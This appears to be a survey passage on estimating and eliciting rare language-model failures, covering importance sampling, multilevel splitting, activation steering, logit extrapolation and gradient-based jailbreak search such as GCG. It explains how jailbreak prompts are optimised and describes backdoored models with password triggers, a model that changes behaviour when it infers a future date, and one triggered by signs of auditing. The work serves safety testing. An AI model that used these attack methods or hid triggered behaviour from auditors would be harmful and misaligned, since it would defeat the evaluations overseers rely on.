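The gradient-guided swap comes from greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. That algorithm looks for the single best prompt, but with the accept-or-reject rule, the search samples prompts in known proportions. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each so that the starting point would not matter, and kept the next 2,048. This gave 65,536 usable samples out of about 98,000, so MHIS used 1.5 times as many samples in total as ITGIS.

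### Two extrapolations from internal values

Both samplers give an estimate of zero unless they find a hit. The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs from D and extrapolate from its internal values, so they can give a nonzero estimate without any hits.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler method. For each input, it records the target token's logit minus the largest logit. It fits a bell curve to these differences and estimates how much of the curve lies at or above zero, where the target token would have the largest logit. Wu and Hilton used a slightly more flexible formula and tuned its four parameters against the true rates.

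Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works on the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. It transforms them to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then looks for the shortest vector of transformed activations that would make the model output the target token, and treats that vector's direction as the most important one. QLD splits each sampled activation vector into a component a along this direction and a remainder b.

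The method then combines the a from each input with the b from every other input. If the two parts are independent, each combination can be treated as a real sample, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion synthetic samples. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The program can count the matches without checking each sample, because for any given b, the values of a that produce the target token form a single interval. It can sort the a values once and then look up how many fall inside each interval.

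If a and b matter equally, QLD needs roughly 1/√p inputs instead of 1/p, or about 32,000 for a rate of 10^-9. If only a matters, the new combinations add nothing. Treating a and b as independent is also an approximation, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its estimates improved at first but levelled off while still worse than those of the importance samplers, which suggests that the independence assumption limits its accuracy.

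### Which method won, and at what cost

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e of a true rate p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows, with lower being better.

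| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would almost always give an estimate of zero. Both gradient-guided samplers did better than QLD on average, QLD did better than GLD, and GLD was barely better than the constant guess.

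ITGIS was best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models behaving less like linear functions of their input tokens and depending more on how tokens interact. The "A for American" prompts fit this account. They end with a random letter and "for", so the model's best guess may depend on whether that letter appeared earlier. On these prompts, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the 4-layer model, while ITGIS had a loss of 2.30, little better than the constant guess. But on random Spanish tokens, ITGIS beat MHIS at every model size.

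The budgets were equal only for a single target token. QLD uses the same 65,536 inputs for every token, but ITGIS and MHIS need a fresh run for each, so running either of them on 256 tokens takes at least about 17 million model calls, plus gradient computations. Plain sampling can also reuse its inputs, and 17 million draws would produce a token with a rate of 10^-6 about 17 times. Plain sampling would still fail on the rarest tokens, but it would be a serious alternative for testing a long list of behaviours at the more common end of this range.

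The study covers only single-token behaviours, and in real use a developer could filter out a forbidden token. The failures that worry people usually involve long replies or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation despite its worse scores, because it might work where no search can find a hit, as in the hash-function example.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a more practical use. A model might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice a wrong detail, such as an implausible president. They could instead randomise the details they are unsure of. A few of the resulting articles might convince the model, and a good estimator could detect the danger even if testers never sampled one of them. No existing method can do this for a large model. QLD uses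 only the last layer, and Hilton expects that better methods would have to use earlier layers.

### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling relies on finding a good proposal in advance. Multilevel splitting reaches the rare event in stages. The tester chooses a graded signal to serve as the score, and a series of thresholds L1 < L2 < … < Lk, with the last one marking a hit. An input that passes one threshold has passed all the lower ones, so

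p = Pr(score ≥ L1) × Pr(score ≥ L2, given ≥ L1) × … × Pr(score ≥ Lk, given ≥ L(k−1)).

If each factor is 1/10, six of them multiply to 10^-6, and each is easy to estimate by itself.

The program first draws N inputs from D and scores them. It sets the first threshold so that the top tenth pass, discards the rest, and copies the remaining inputs until there are N again. It then makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that would take an input below the threshold. The changes follow a rule like the one in MHIS, so that the population represents D restricted to inputs above the threshold. The program then sets the next threshold so that the top tenth of this new population pass, and repeats. When the threshold reaches the level of a hit, the program multiplies together the fractions that passed each threshold to estimate the hit rate.

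If the draws were independent, each stage would add 9/N to the squared relative error. Six stages would then need N = 5,400 for an error of 10%, or about 32,000 draws in all. In practice the modified copies resemble each other, so more draws are needed. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give the number as N × |log10 p|, compared with 100/p for plain sampling. With N at 20,000, estimating a rate of 10^-5 takes about 100,000 draws instead of 10 million. Each time the rate falls by a factor of ten, plain sampling needs ten times as many draws, while splitting needs only one more stage.

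Engineers have used this method for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail, and usually call it subset simulation. Statisticians call it "splitting", according to *Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement* (2022). In 2019 Webb and colleagues applied it to image classifiers. Pixels suit the method because a program can change them by tiny amounts. At about the same time, Uesato and colleagues estimated failure rates for agents in a driving game and other simulations, using the failures of weaker agents to choose the test situations.

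Splitting depends on the graded score. If a model fails only when a particular password appears, and every other input gets the same score, the program can't select a top tenth to keep. The score can also be misleading. If the inputs that score well at an early stage lead to only one kind of failure, the program may discard the inputs that would have led to all the other kinds, and the estimate will usually be too low.

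### Splitting in activation space

Splitting is awkward to apply to text because changing one word can change a reply completely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore apply it to activations. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), uses the same models, input distributions and kind of target token as Wu and Hilton's study.

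GA-AMLS runs the model on inputs from D, records activations near the model's output, and rescales them much as QLD does. It then fits a smooth distribution to them, with heavier tails than a bell curve because extreme activations are fairly common in language models. Next, it follows the splitting procedure, using artificial lists of activations instead of prompts. Each list's score is the target token's logit minus the largest other logit, so a score of zero or more is a hit. Scoring a list requires running only the last step of the model. The gradient in the method's name is that of the fitted distribution, and it steers the random changes towards activations typical of D, while the rising thresholds move the population of lists towards the target token.

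Parulekar and Liu also object to how Wu and Hilton scored the estimators. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often found no hits and returned exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. A tester wouldn't have the true rates in practice, so the adjusted scores overstate how useful these samplers would be.

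Their replacement for the loss, for an estimate e and a true rate p, is the integral

∫ (t − p) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e,

with a further weight that makes the same relative error count about equally for rare and very rare tokens. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero. The exponent α sets the cost of underestimation. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. At 2, with ε at zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, under which the low estimate costs almost five times as much.

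The ranking depends on that choice. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. At α = 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS. QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, which improves its score when underestimates are penalised heavily. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token. A developer checking that a catastrophic failure is rare enough might therefore prefer QLD, while one deciding which of many alarms to investigate might prefer GA-AMLS.

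The true rates are uncertain at the bottom of the range. A token with a rate of 10^-9 should appear only about four times in 2^32 samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu find that this noise is too small to explain the differences between the methods. A more basic problem is that an extreme list of activations may not correspond to any text, so GA-AMLS can assign probability to failures that no prompt would cause. It can also miss real failures because the fitted distribution has the wrong shape. It greatly underestimated some rates on the hexadecimal prompts, which Parulekar and Liu trace to a poor fit in the tails. Nobody has yet tested the method on a model with more than four layers.

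### Splitting with black-box access

Eshra and colleagues used a method called RARETRAP to test for very long and repetitive replies. It applies splitting to models that testers can reach only through their normal interface. RARETRAP generates each prompt from a list of 200 random numbers, so it can make small changes to the numbers instead of the words. It scores each prompt by the length of the reply in tokens, or by a measure of how repetitive the reply is. Each run starts with 1,000 prompts, and each later stage keeps the top 100 and generates 900 more.

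For example, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would write at least 6,000 tokens in reply to one of these strange prompts. The top tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 492 tokens. In the next two sets, the cutoffs for the top tenth were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. In the last set, 233 of the 1,000 replies reached 6,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.3 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would be expected to produce about one reply that long.

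Most of the rates in the study were much higher. In 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced a hit, so the program stopped without splitting. For GPT-5.4, the estimated rate of replies over 20,000 tokens was 1.3%, which plain sampling could have measured with a similar number of prompts. Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against plain sampling in four cases, with five runs each, and the averages agreed within the margin of error. They make no claim about its accuracy at much lower rates. The splitting procedure could reach lower rates, but it is not known whether the estimates would stay reliable.

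Reply length is also an unusually helpful score, because a reply must pass 5,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000. With one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, 93% of the prompts in the last set reached 20,000 tokens, although the threshold for entering that set was only 1,267. There is no such obvious measure of progress towards a reply that contains a dangerous instruction.

Wang and colleagues try to learn a score from examples. They score each conversation by how close its internal activations in Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, are to those of known jailbreaks. They then simulate a population of users in which a chosen fraction are attackers. When at least 1 in 1,000 users was an attacker, the estimated rate of jailbreaks differed from the reference rate by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the test cannot confirm that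 the estimates were that accurate. The method also needs labelled examples of failures, so it is limited to behaviours that someone has already found.

### Steering a model towards rare replies

All these methods estimate hit rates among prompts. Importance sampling is easier to apply to hit rates among the replies to one fixed prompt, because a tester who can see the token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of any reply.

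Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by steering the target model. They collect examples of safe and unsafe text, average the model's activations over each set at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful replies more likely. They sample replies from the steered model, have a judge mark the harmful ones, and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

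These weights can become extremely uneven in long replies. If two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, their probabilities for the whole reply differ by a factor of about 14,000. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, every token is sampled from the original model, so the rest of the reply doesn't affect the weight. Switching works when the opening words largely determine whether the model will comply.

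The tester has to choose how strongly to steer, how much to blend and when to switch. Too little steering yields few hits, but too much produces harmful replies that the original model would hardly ever write. Angell and colleagues try random settings on a tenth of the requests, use the weighted hits to select the combination closest to the ideal proposal, and then use that combination for every request.

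With 1,000 steered replies per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and for invented facts in reply to harmless questions, and it helped most where these behaviours were rarest.

The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. The method produces much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which plain sampling could not feasibly check. The method also requires white-box access, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate.

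### Sampling rare replies without a second model

Splitting also works on replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the target model write many replies in parallel and pause it at intervals. At each pause they sort the unfinished replies into groups, for example by the model's activations, then copy or drop replies so that each group has about the same number. The replies in each group share the group's total weight equally.

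Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished replies look harmless and 10 look as though they may turn toxic. After the pause there are 500 of each, but the harmless-looking replies together still carry 99% of the weight and the suspicious ones carry 1%. Half the computation now goes to replies that might become hits, and all the text still comes from the original model. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, although a poor grouping wastes samples. The tester can also reuse the same samples after changing the definition of a hit, whereas a proposal built for one definition may miss hits under another.

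Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a random walk instead. The program cuts a finished reply at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result so that replies with extreme scores become more common by a known factor. It then combines samples taken at several strengths of this bias. They demonstrate the method on a small model trained on children's stories, where the rare event is a story that is very hard to read. The walk depends on a score that changes gradually, as readability does.

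### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Developers often have a version of a model with less safety training, in which harmful replies are common. Pernice and Aranguri use such a version to predict how rare harmful replies are in the safer model, a method they call logit path extrapolation. They tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a version of that model with the activation direction responsible for refusals removed.

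Both models process the same text, and the program mixes their logits before it draws each token. A parameter α sets the mixture, from 0 for the version that doesn't refuse to 1 for the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, when the rate is below about one half. If the mixed model complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line would predict a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

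The program starts at α = 0.95 and moves down in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then moves back up towards 1, sampling more replies at each step (at most 100 in the experiments), and stops when no replies at a step comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends it to α = 1.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the methods on harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100. They measured how well each method separated requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never would. Logit path extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. It also beat importance sampling, but the proposal in that comparison was just the version of the model that doesn't refuse, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control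 the weights.

The test measures whether the method puts requests in the right order, which is easier than estimating their rates correctly. The straight line was observed in only one pair of models and has no theory behind it, and the method lacks importance sampling's guarantee of being right on average. But it can be used with any test that a model passes or fails, including an entire multi-turn red-teaming procedure. The tester would run the procedure on the mixed models, where it succeeds often, and extend the line to the original. This still requires a version of the model in which the behaviour is common, and a tester who doesn't yet know the behaviour has no obvious way to make one.

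## Following gradients to an input that triggers the behaviour

A tester who needs only one example of a behaviour does not have to track how likely each input is under D, as importance sampling requires, so the search can move towards whatever scores highest. With white-box access, the tester can use the gradient to choose the direction. For images, a program can shift every pixel slightly in that direction and repeat. Text is made of discrete tokens, with nothing between "rain" and "snow", so a search through text has to swap whole tokens, using the gradient as a rough guide to which swaps to try.

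### A derivative with respect to a word

To take the derivative, the program has to write the prompt as numbers. It represents a prompt of m tokens as a table e with m rows and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Row i has a 1 in the column of the token at position i and a 0 in every other column, so the representation is called one-hot.

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents that token inside the network. This lookup has no derivative. But as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, multiplying a one-hot row by the matrix of all embeddings gives the same list, and this multiplication is differentiable.

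The search also needs a score, J. If the aim is to make the model write a particular text y of r tokens, the usual score is the log probability of that text,

J = Σ log Pr(y_j | prompt, y_1 … y_(j−1)), summed over j = 1 to r.

Write G[i, v] for the derivative of J with respect to the entry in row i and column v. Swapping token a for token b at position i lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The first-order estimate of the effect is therefore

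J(after) − J(before) ≈ G[i, b] − G[i, a].

One backward pass through the network gives every entry of G. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is an estimate for each of about 2.6 million possible swaps. Wu and Hilton's samplers in the previous section use the same estimate. It treats J as a straight line from one token to the other, but derivatives are accurate only for changes much smaller than a swap.

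### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by using the gradient only to make a shortlist. It starts from an arbitrary prompt of fixed length and repeats the following steps.

1. It runs the model on the current prompt and computes G with one backward pass.
2. At each position, it shortlists the k tokens with the highest values of G.
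3. It creates B candidate prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist for that position.
4. It runs the model on every candidate and computes the true score.
5. It keeps the best candidate as the new prompt.

Versions of the search differ in small ways. The one in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) keeps the current prompt if no candidate beats it. Many programs discard candidates whose tokens would change if they were converted to text and tokenized again.

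In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran GCG with 20 tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. A run tests 256,000 prompts, but each step tries only about one in 5,000 of the 2.6 million swaps in the example above. On Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open-weight model, a run took about an hour on one graphics card, compared with two and a half hours for the same algorithm in an older program. Nearly all the computation goes into testing candidates. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the gradient adds less than 1% to a step with 512 candidates.

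### One step by hand

A toy model takes two words as input, each from a vocabulary of "sun", "drizzle", "rain" and "hurricane". It assigns these words wetness values of 0, 1, 2 and 5, and adds the values of the two input words to get w. The score is the logit of the target word "umbrella", which the model computes as 6w − w². The score rises until w = 3, then falls to reflect that severe weather would wreck an umbrella.

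The current prompt is "sun drizzle", so w is 1 and the score is 5. The derivative of 6w − w² is 6 − 2w, which is 4 here. Each word's entry in G is 4 times its wetness value, so the entries are 0, 4, 8 and 20 at both positions. Subtracting the entry of the word being replaced gives the estimates below.

| New prompt | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| hurricane drizzle | +20 | −5 |
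| sun hurricane | +16 | 0 |
| rain drizzle | +8 | +4 |
| drizzle drizzle | +4 | +3 |
| sun rain | +4 | +3 |
| sun sun | −4 | −5 |

With k = 2, the shortlist at each position is "hurricane" and "rain". The program runs the model on all four candidates. "Hurricane drizzle" has the highest estimate, but its true score is 0, so the program rejects it. "Rain drizzle" scores 9 and becomes the new prompt. At this prompt, w is 3 and the derivative is zero, so the gradient can't guide any further changes. That does no harm in this model because 9 is the highest possible score.

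HotFlip, a method from 2018, makes the swap with the best estimate without testing it first. In the toy model, it would move to "hurricane drizzle" and lose all its progress. On real models, HotFlip came last by a clear margin when Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers.

A rough gradient is good enough for the shortlist because the final choice is made using forward passes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the exact gradient with a predicted one that is quicker to compute, and still finds inputs that are much more effective than random strings. But the random strings involved no search, so this comparison cannot show how much of the success comes from the gradient.

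### Relaxing tokens into mixtures

Instead of swapping tokens, the program can let each row of e hold any non-negative weights that add up to 1. A position could then be 60% "hurricane" and 40% "sun", and the model would receive the weighted average of the two embeddings. The weights can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient methods apply. At the end, the program rounds each position to a single token.

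Rounding a mixture to a single token can undo the gains from following gradients. In the toy model, the mixture above followed by "sun" has a wetness of 3 and a perfect score of 9. Rounding the mixture to its most likely token gives "hurricane sun", which scores 5.

The Gumbel-softmax trick reduces the problem by keeping the mixtures close to single tokens throughout. If π_v is the current probability of token v at some position, its weight is

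exp((log π_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_u exp((log π_u + g_u)/τ),

where each g is fresh random noise from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, the weights approach a one-hot row, with the chosen token drawn according to π. At higher values of τ the mixture is blurrier, but the gradient is smoother.

### Gradient-Based Red Teaming

In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) used this trick to search for any unsafe reply instead of one fixed text. They fed a prompt of six token mixtures into LaMDA, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, and applied the same trick to each of the four tokens in its reply. A safety classifier then took the reply, still in the form of mixtures, and gave the probability that it was safe. Since every stage was differentiable, the program could calculate how the prompt's weights affected that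 probability and adjust them to lower it, while keeping the model and the classifier fixed.

Wichers and colleagues also tried three variants of the basic method. The first hid the prompt from the classifier, so that it scored only the reply. The second added a realism penalty for prompts to which a language model assigned low probability. The third trained a language model to write the prompts instead of adjusting them directly.

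The main comparison was with a searcher trained by reinforcement learning, using a method that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Each method supplied 200 prompts, and another 200 came from a collection of toxic messages that people had written to provoke chatbots. LaMDA wrote replies of up to 15 tokens, which were judged by a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of each set of 200 prompts that was both unique and successful. Two of the researchers also rated 50 prompts from each automated method for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5.

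| Method | Unsafe, judged on reply alone | Unsafe, judged on prompt and reply | Unsafe, by the classifier used in the search | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient method | 12% | 33% | 71% | 1.7 |
| With realism penalty | 62% | 86% | 94% | 2.3 |
| Classifier sees reply only | 57% | 42% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Trained prompt writer | 19% | 20% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 11% | 10% | 5.0 |
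| Human-written prompts | 4% | 3% | 1% | not rated |

Three of the four gradient variants beat reinforcement learning on hits, and the basic one did so only when the judge could also see the prompt. But raters gave the reinforcement learning prompts the lowest possible toxicity score and perfect marks for coherence, while the realism variant's prompts were mostly toxic themselves. An unsafe reply is more worrying when the question is innocent than when it is abusive. However, the reinforcement learning prompts were repetitive, and drawing 400 instead of 200 raised the number of unique successes only from 22 to 24.

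Wichers and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly, trying 500 to 1,000 settings for each gradient variant but at most 40 for the reinforcement learning searcher. A gradient run took three to five minutes and produced one prompt, so 200 prompts took 10 to 17 hours of machine time. The reinforcement learning searcher took two hours to train, on a different set of processors, and could then generate prompts quickly.

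On a version of LaMDA with extra safety training, the basic gradient method still succeeded with about a fifth of its prompts. The reply-only variant and the reinforcement learning searcher found almost nothing. This suggests that the gradient can help when unsafe replies are rare, since reinforcement learning then has few successes to learn from.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because the model was small, the replies were a few words long, and the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning searchers built since 2022. Relaxation methods have also done poorly in later comparisons. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GBDA and PEZ both performed worse than GCG and its descendants. GBDA uses the same Gumbel-softmax trick to reach a fixed target text, and PEZ rounds to real tokens at every step. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) tested whether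 a relaxation method called HardPrompts could recover 20-token prompts from the activations they had caused in the small model GPT-2. HardPrompts ran for an average of 102 minutes per prompt and recovered none.

### Scores that stand in poorly for the behaviour

How well a search works depends on how closely its score tracks the behaviour. GCG usually scores an input by the probability that the model's reply begins with a fixed phrase, such as one that signals agreement, because that is easy to compute. The model may write the phrase and then decline, or it may show the behaviour in words that the score doesn't count, so reading complete replies shows whether the score works.

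Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on Gemma 3 12B by replacing the stock opening with the first words of a real reply from a version of the model with its refusals removed. The inputs they found this way had a median success rate on new requests more than 1.5 times as high. Changing the scoring formula while keeping the stock opening brought no consistent gain, so the choice of target text was limiting the search.

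Using a classifier as the score removes the need for a fixed target text, but the classifier's mistakes then affect the search. With the basic method of Wichers and colleagues, 71% of prompts succeeded according to the classifier used in the search, but only 33% did according to an independent judge. Some of the replies were just formatting codes. Several variants also drifted into German, probably because the classifier had seen little German and often misjudged it. The simplest way to detect such mistakes is to check the results with a second judge not used in the search.

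A search can also reach a high score in a way nobody intended. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to write a sentence for a story about a politician's healthcare plan. The sentence was meant to make "rash", in the sense of hasty, the likely next word. The optimiser inserted "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" likely in the sense of the skin condition instead. In models with a planted password that switches off refusals, it sometimes produced the behaviour by changing the question or the task, without finding the password. Such a result may be useful to a tester looking for any failure, but it doesn't reveal the trigger.

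### Unreadable inputs and the price of fluency

GCG has no reason to prefer real sentences, and its prompts are usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and several languages. They prove that a failure exists, but no user is likely to type them. The common remedy is a fluency penalty. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, or EPO, extends GCG by maximising

f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log p_i,

where f(t) is the original score of prompt t, n is its length, and p_i is the probability that a language model gives to its i-th token after the tokens before it. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts. Suppose λ is 3. A prompt whose tokens each have a probability of 0.001 loses about 21 points, while one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 loses about 7. The more natural prompt wins unless the other scores at least 14 points higher on f. EPO keeps the best prompt for each of several values of λ,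 so the tester can see what each gain in fluency costs.

Graham et al. and Cardoso et al. measured this trade-off with harmless targets, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to one kind of content, such as text about magnets. When Graham et al. counted only outputs about as predictable as human writing, EPO beat plain GCG on 92% of the features. It also beat GPT-4o, which had a description of the feature and examples but no gradients, on 97%. Cardoso et al. ignored fluency when scoring, and GCG beat EPO on 63% of 486 features. Their version of GCG also worked on six separate prompts at once, which may account for part of its lead.

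When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, increasing the penalty's weight, λ, gave weaker activations across the whole test set. At λ = 1, three raters found the prompts no easier to interpret than those found without the penalty. Prompts that activated a feature very strongly tended to be interpretable even without a penalty. Their own method, ADAPT, introduces the penalty gradually, so it hardly affects the early search.

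In the study by Wichers and colleagues, by contrast, the realism penalty raised the success rate, and they suggest this was because it made the prompts more varied. A fluency penalty therefore doesn't always make the search less successful, though the prompts in that study were still far from natural. Text that repeats one word many times can also score as fluent, because it is very predictable to a language model. Graham and colleagues exclude text that is too predictable as well as text that is not predictable enough.

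### Local optima

GCG changes one token at a time and keeps the best result, so it can get stuck where every one-token swap lowers the score but changing two or three tokens together would raise it. Repeated runs ending at different scores are a sign of this. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt on features that are hard to activate, and the gap between the best and worst run was typically a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from text written by a language model led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

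The obvious precaution is to run the search from several independent starting points. ADAPT goes further by building its starting prompts from likely words, added one at a time, and keeping the best few. It then keeps separate groups of prompts so that one early success does not crowd out the rest. It beat GCG on 70% of the features. Graham and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite EPO's prompts every 50 steps, which allowed larger jumps and beat plain EPO on 57% of features. A low score from a single run is therefore weak evidence that no better input exists.

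### Transfer between models

A tester with only black-box access to a model can search on an open-weight model and hope that the input it finds also works on the target. Running the input on the target immediately shows whether it does. The tester can also use both models during the search, as the optimiser PAL does, with a stand-in supplying the gradients to shortlist candidates and the target scoring them. However, Ben-Tov and Sharif used the target as its own stand-in, so their results do not show how much less effective the search would be with a different one.

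Transfer from another model is especially unsuited to finding hidden behaviours, because a trigger that researchers plant in one model's weights leaves no trace in another model's gradients. Cardoso and colleagues rule out stand-in models for the similar reason that each feature is specific to one model.

Wichers and colleagues trained LaMDA to reply safely to 224 of the prompts they had found, then repeated the search. The success rate of the reply-only variant fell from 57% to 10%. The retraining made the model more resistant to this search, but Wu and Hilton note that such protection generally transfers poorly to other search methods. A clean result from the search that supplied the training data is therefore weaker evidence than a clean result from a different search.

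### Gradients that carry no information

Sometimes the score hardly changes until the whole trigger is in place. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly when a password appeared, then searched for the password by looking for inputs that made wrong answers more likely. When the password was the single word "flower", EPO recovered it in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. With two or three words, neither method succeeded. Gradient search and multilevel splitting both fail on such all-or-nothing triggers because an input with half the password scores no better than an input with none of it.

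A tester can check for this by comparing the estimated and actual changes for a sample of swaps. If swaps with high estimates do no better than random ones, the gradient is not guiding the search.

A better score can help when the trigger is broader. In another model, the trigger was any sign that someone was auditing it, and EPO failed when it optimised for wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to detect the trigger and used its output as the score. Prompts optimised for this score produced the behaviour almost every time. Training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown behaviour would not have.

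### What the gradient adds to random swaps

GCG tests so many candidates that it might do nearly as well without a gradient. To examine this, Cardoso and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of token swaps with the swaps' actual effect on the score. Among swaps from the top 1,024 tokens, improvements were almost equally common at every rank, though the largest were concentrated near the top. Among swaps from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens improved the score more often. The gradient can thus separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but it orders the promising ones poorly. This fits GCG's practice of drawing at random from a long shortlist.

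Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison is the most direct test on large models. They ran 14 optimisers with the same compute limit on four open-weight models, using 15 requests and three random starts for each request, and ranked the optimisers in each case by the best score reached. PAL had an average rank of about 3, GCG about 4.5, and RAL about 5. RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, so it shortlists swaps at random. Average ranks had to differ by at least 1.48 to be statistically significant, so RAL effectively tied with GCG but did worse than PAL.

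The comparison does not isolate the gradient's value, because the methods also differed in how many candidates they tested per step. RAL tested 32, PAL 128 and GCG 512, so with the same computation RAL could take about four times as many steps as PAL and about 16 times as many as GCG. GCG's large batches may partly explain its disappointing result. Average ranks also do not show how large the differences in score were.

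Using the gradient made far more difference in prompt recovery. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* describes a program that rebuilds a prompt from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activations. When the program used the gradient to choose which tokens to try first, it recovered a 20-token prompt in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took 65 minutes, about 140 times as long. Both versions recovered every prompt exactly. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the guided version needed to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 270 tokens, at each position.

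The two results probably differ because the tasks differ in how many tokens would work. In prompt recovery, only one token is right at each position, and the distance to the recorded activations shows how close a guess is, so trying tokens in a good order saves thousands of trials. Many different token swaps make a fixed reply slightly more likely, so random trials soon find one. A hidden behaviour with a narrow trigger also has few right answers, but the tester has no recorded activations to compare guesses with.

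## Letting a language model write and revise the test prompts

Gradient-guided search needs white-box access and often produces prompts that nobody would type. A language model can search without gradients because it can work from the meaning of a prompt. If the tester is looking for flattery, the language model can predict that a message from a nervous author sharing a first novel will elicit more of it than a question about train times. It can also use the reply to a failed prompt to revise the scenario.

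### The loop and its settings

A full search of this kind runs as follows.

1. The tester writes a description of the behaviour, sometimes with example conversations.
2. The searcher writes a set of scenarios, each with a situation and an opening message.
3. The target model replies, once or several times. In longer conversations, the searcher also plays the user.
4. A judge scores each transcript, for example from 1 to 10.
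5. The searcher reads some of the transcripts and scores, then revises its prompts.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has enough hits or the budget runs out.

Suppose the behaviour is replying in rhyme when nobody asked for verse. The searcher begins by asking for an office email, a recipe and a birthday message. The judge gives the first two replies a score of 1 and the birthday message a 4, because two of its lines rhyme. The searcher then asks for a retirement card and a wedding toast. The judge's score is a graded signal here, because a partly rhyming reply scores higher than plain prose. If every reply scored 1, revising these prompts would probably work no better than writing new ones.

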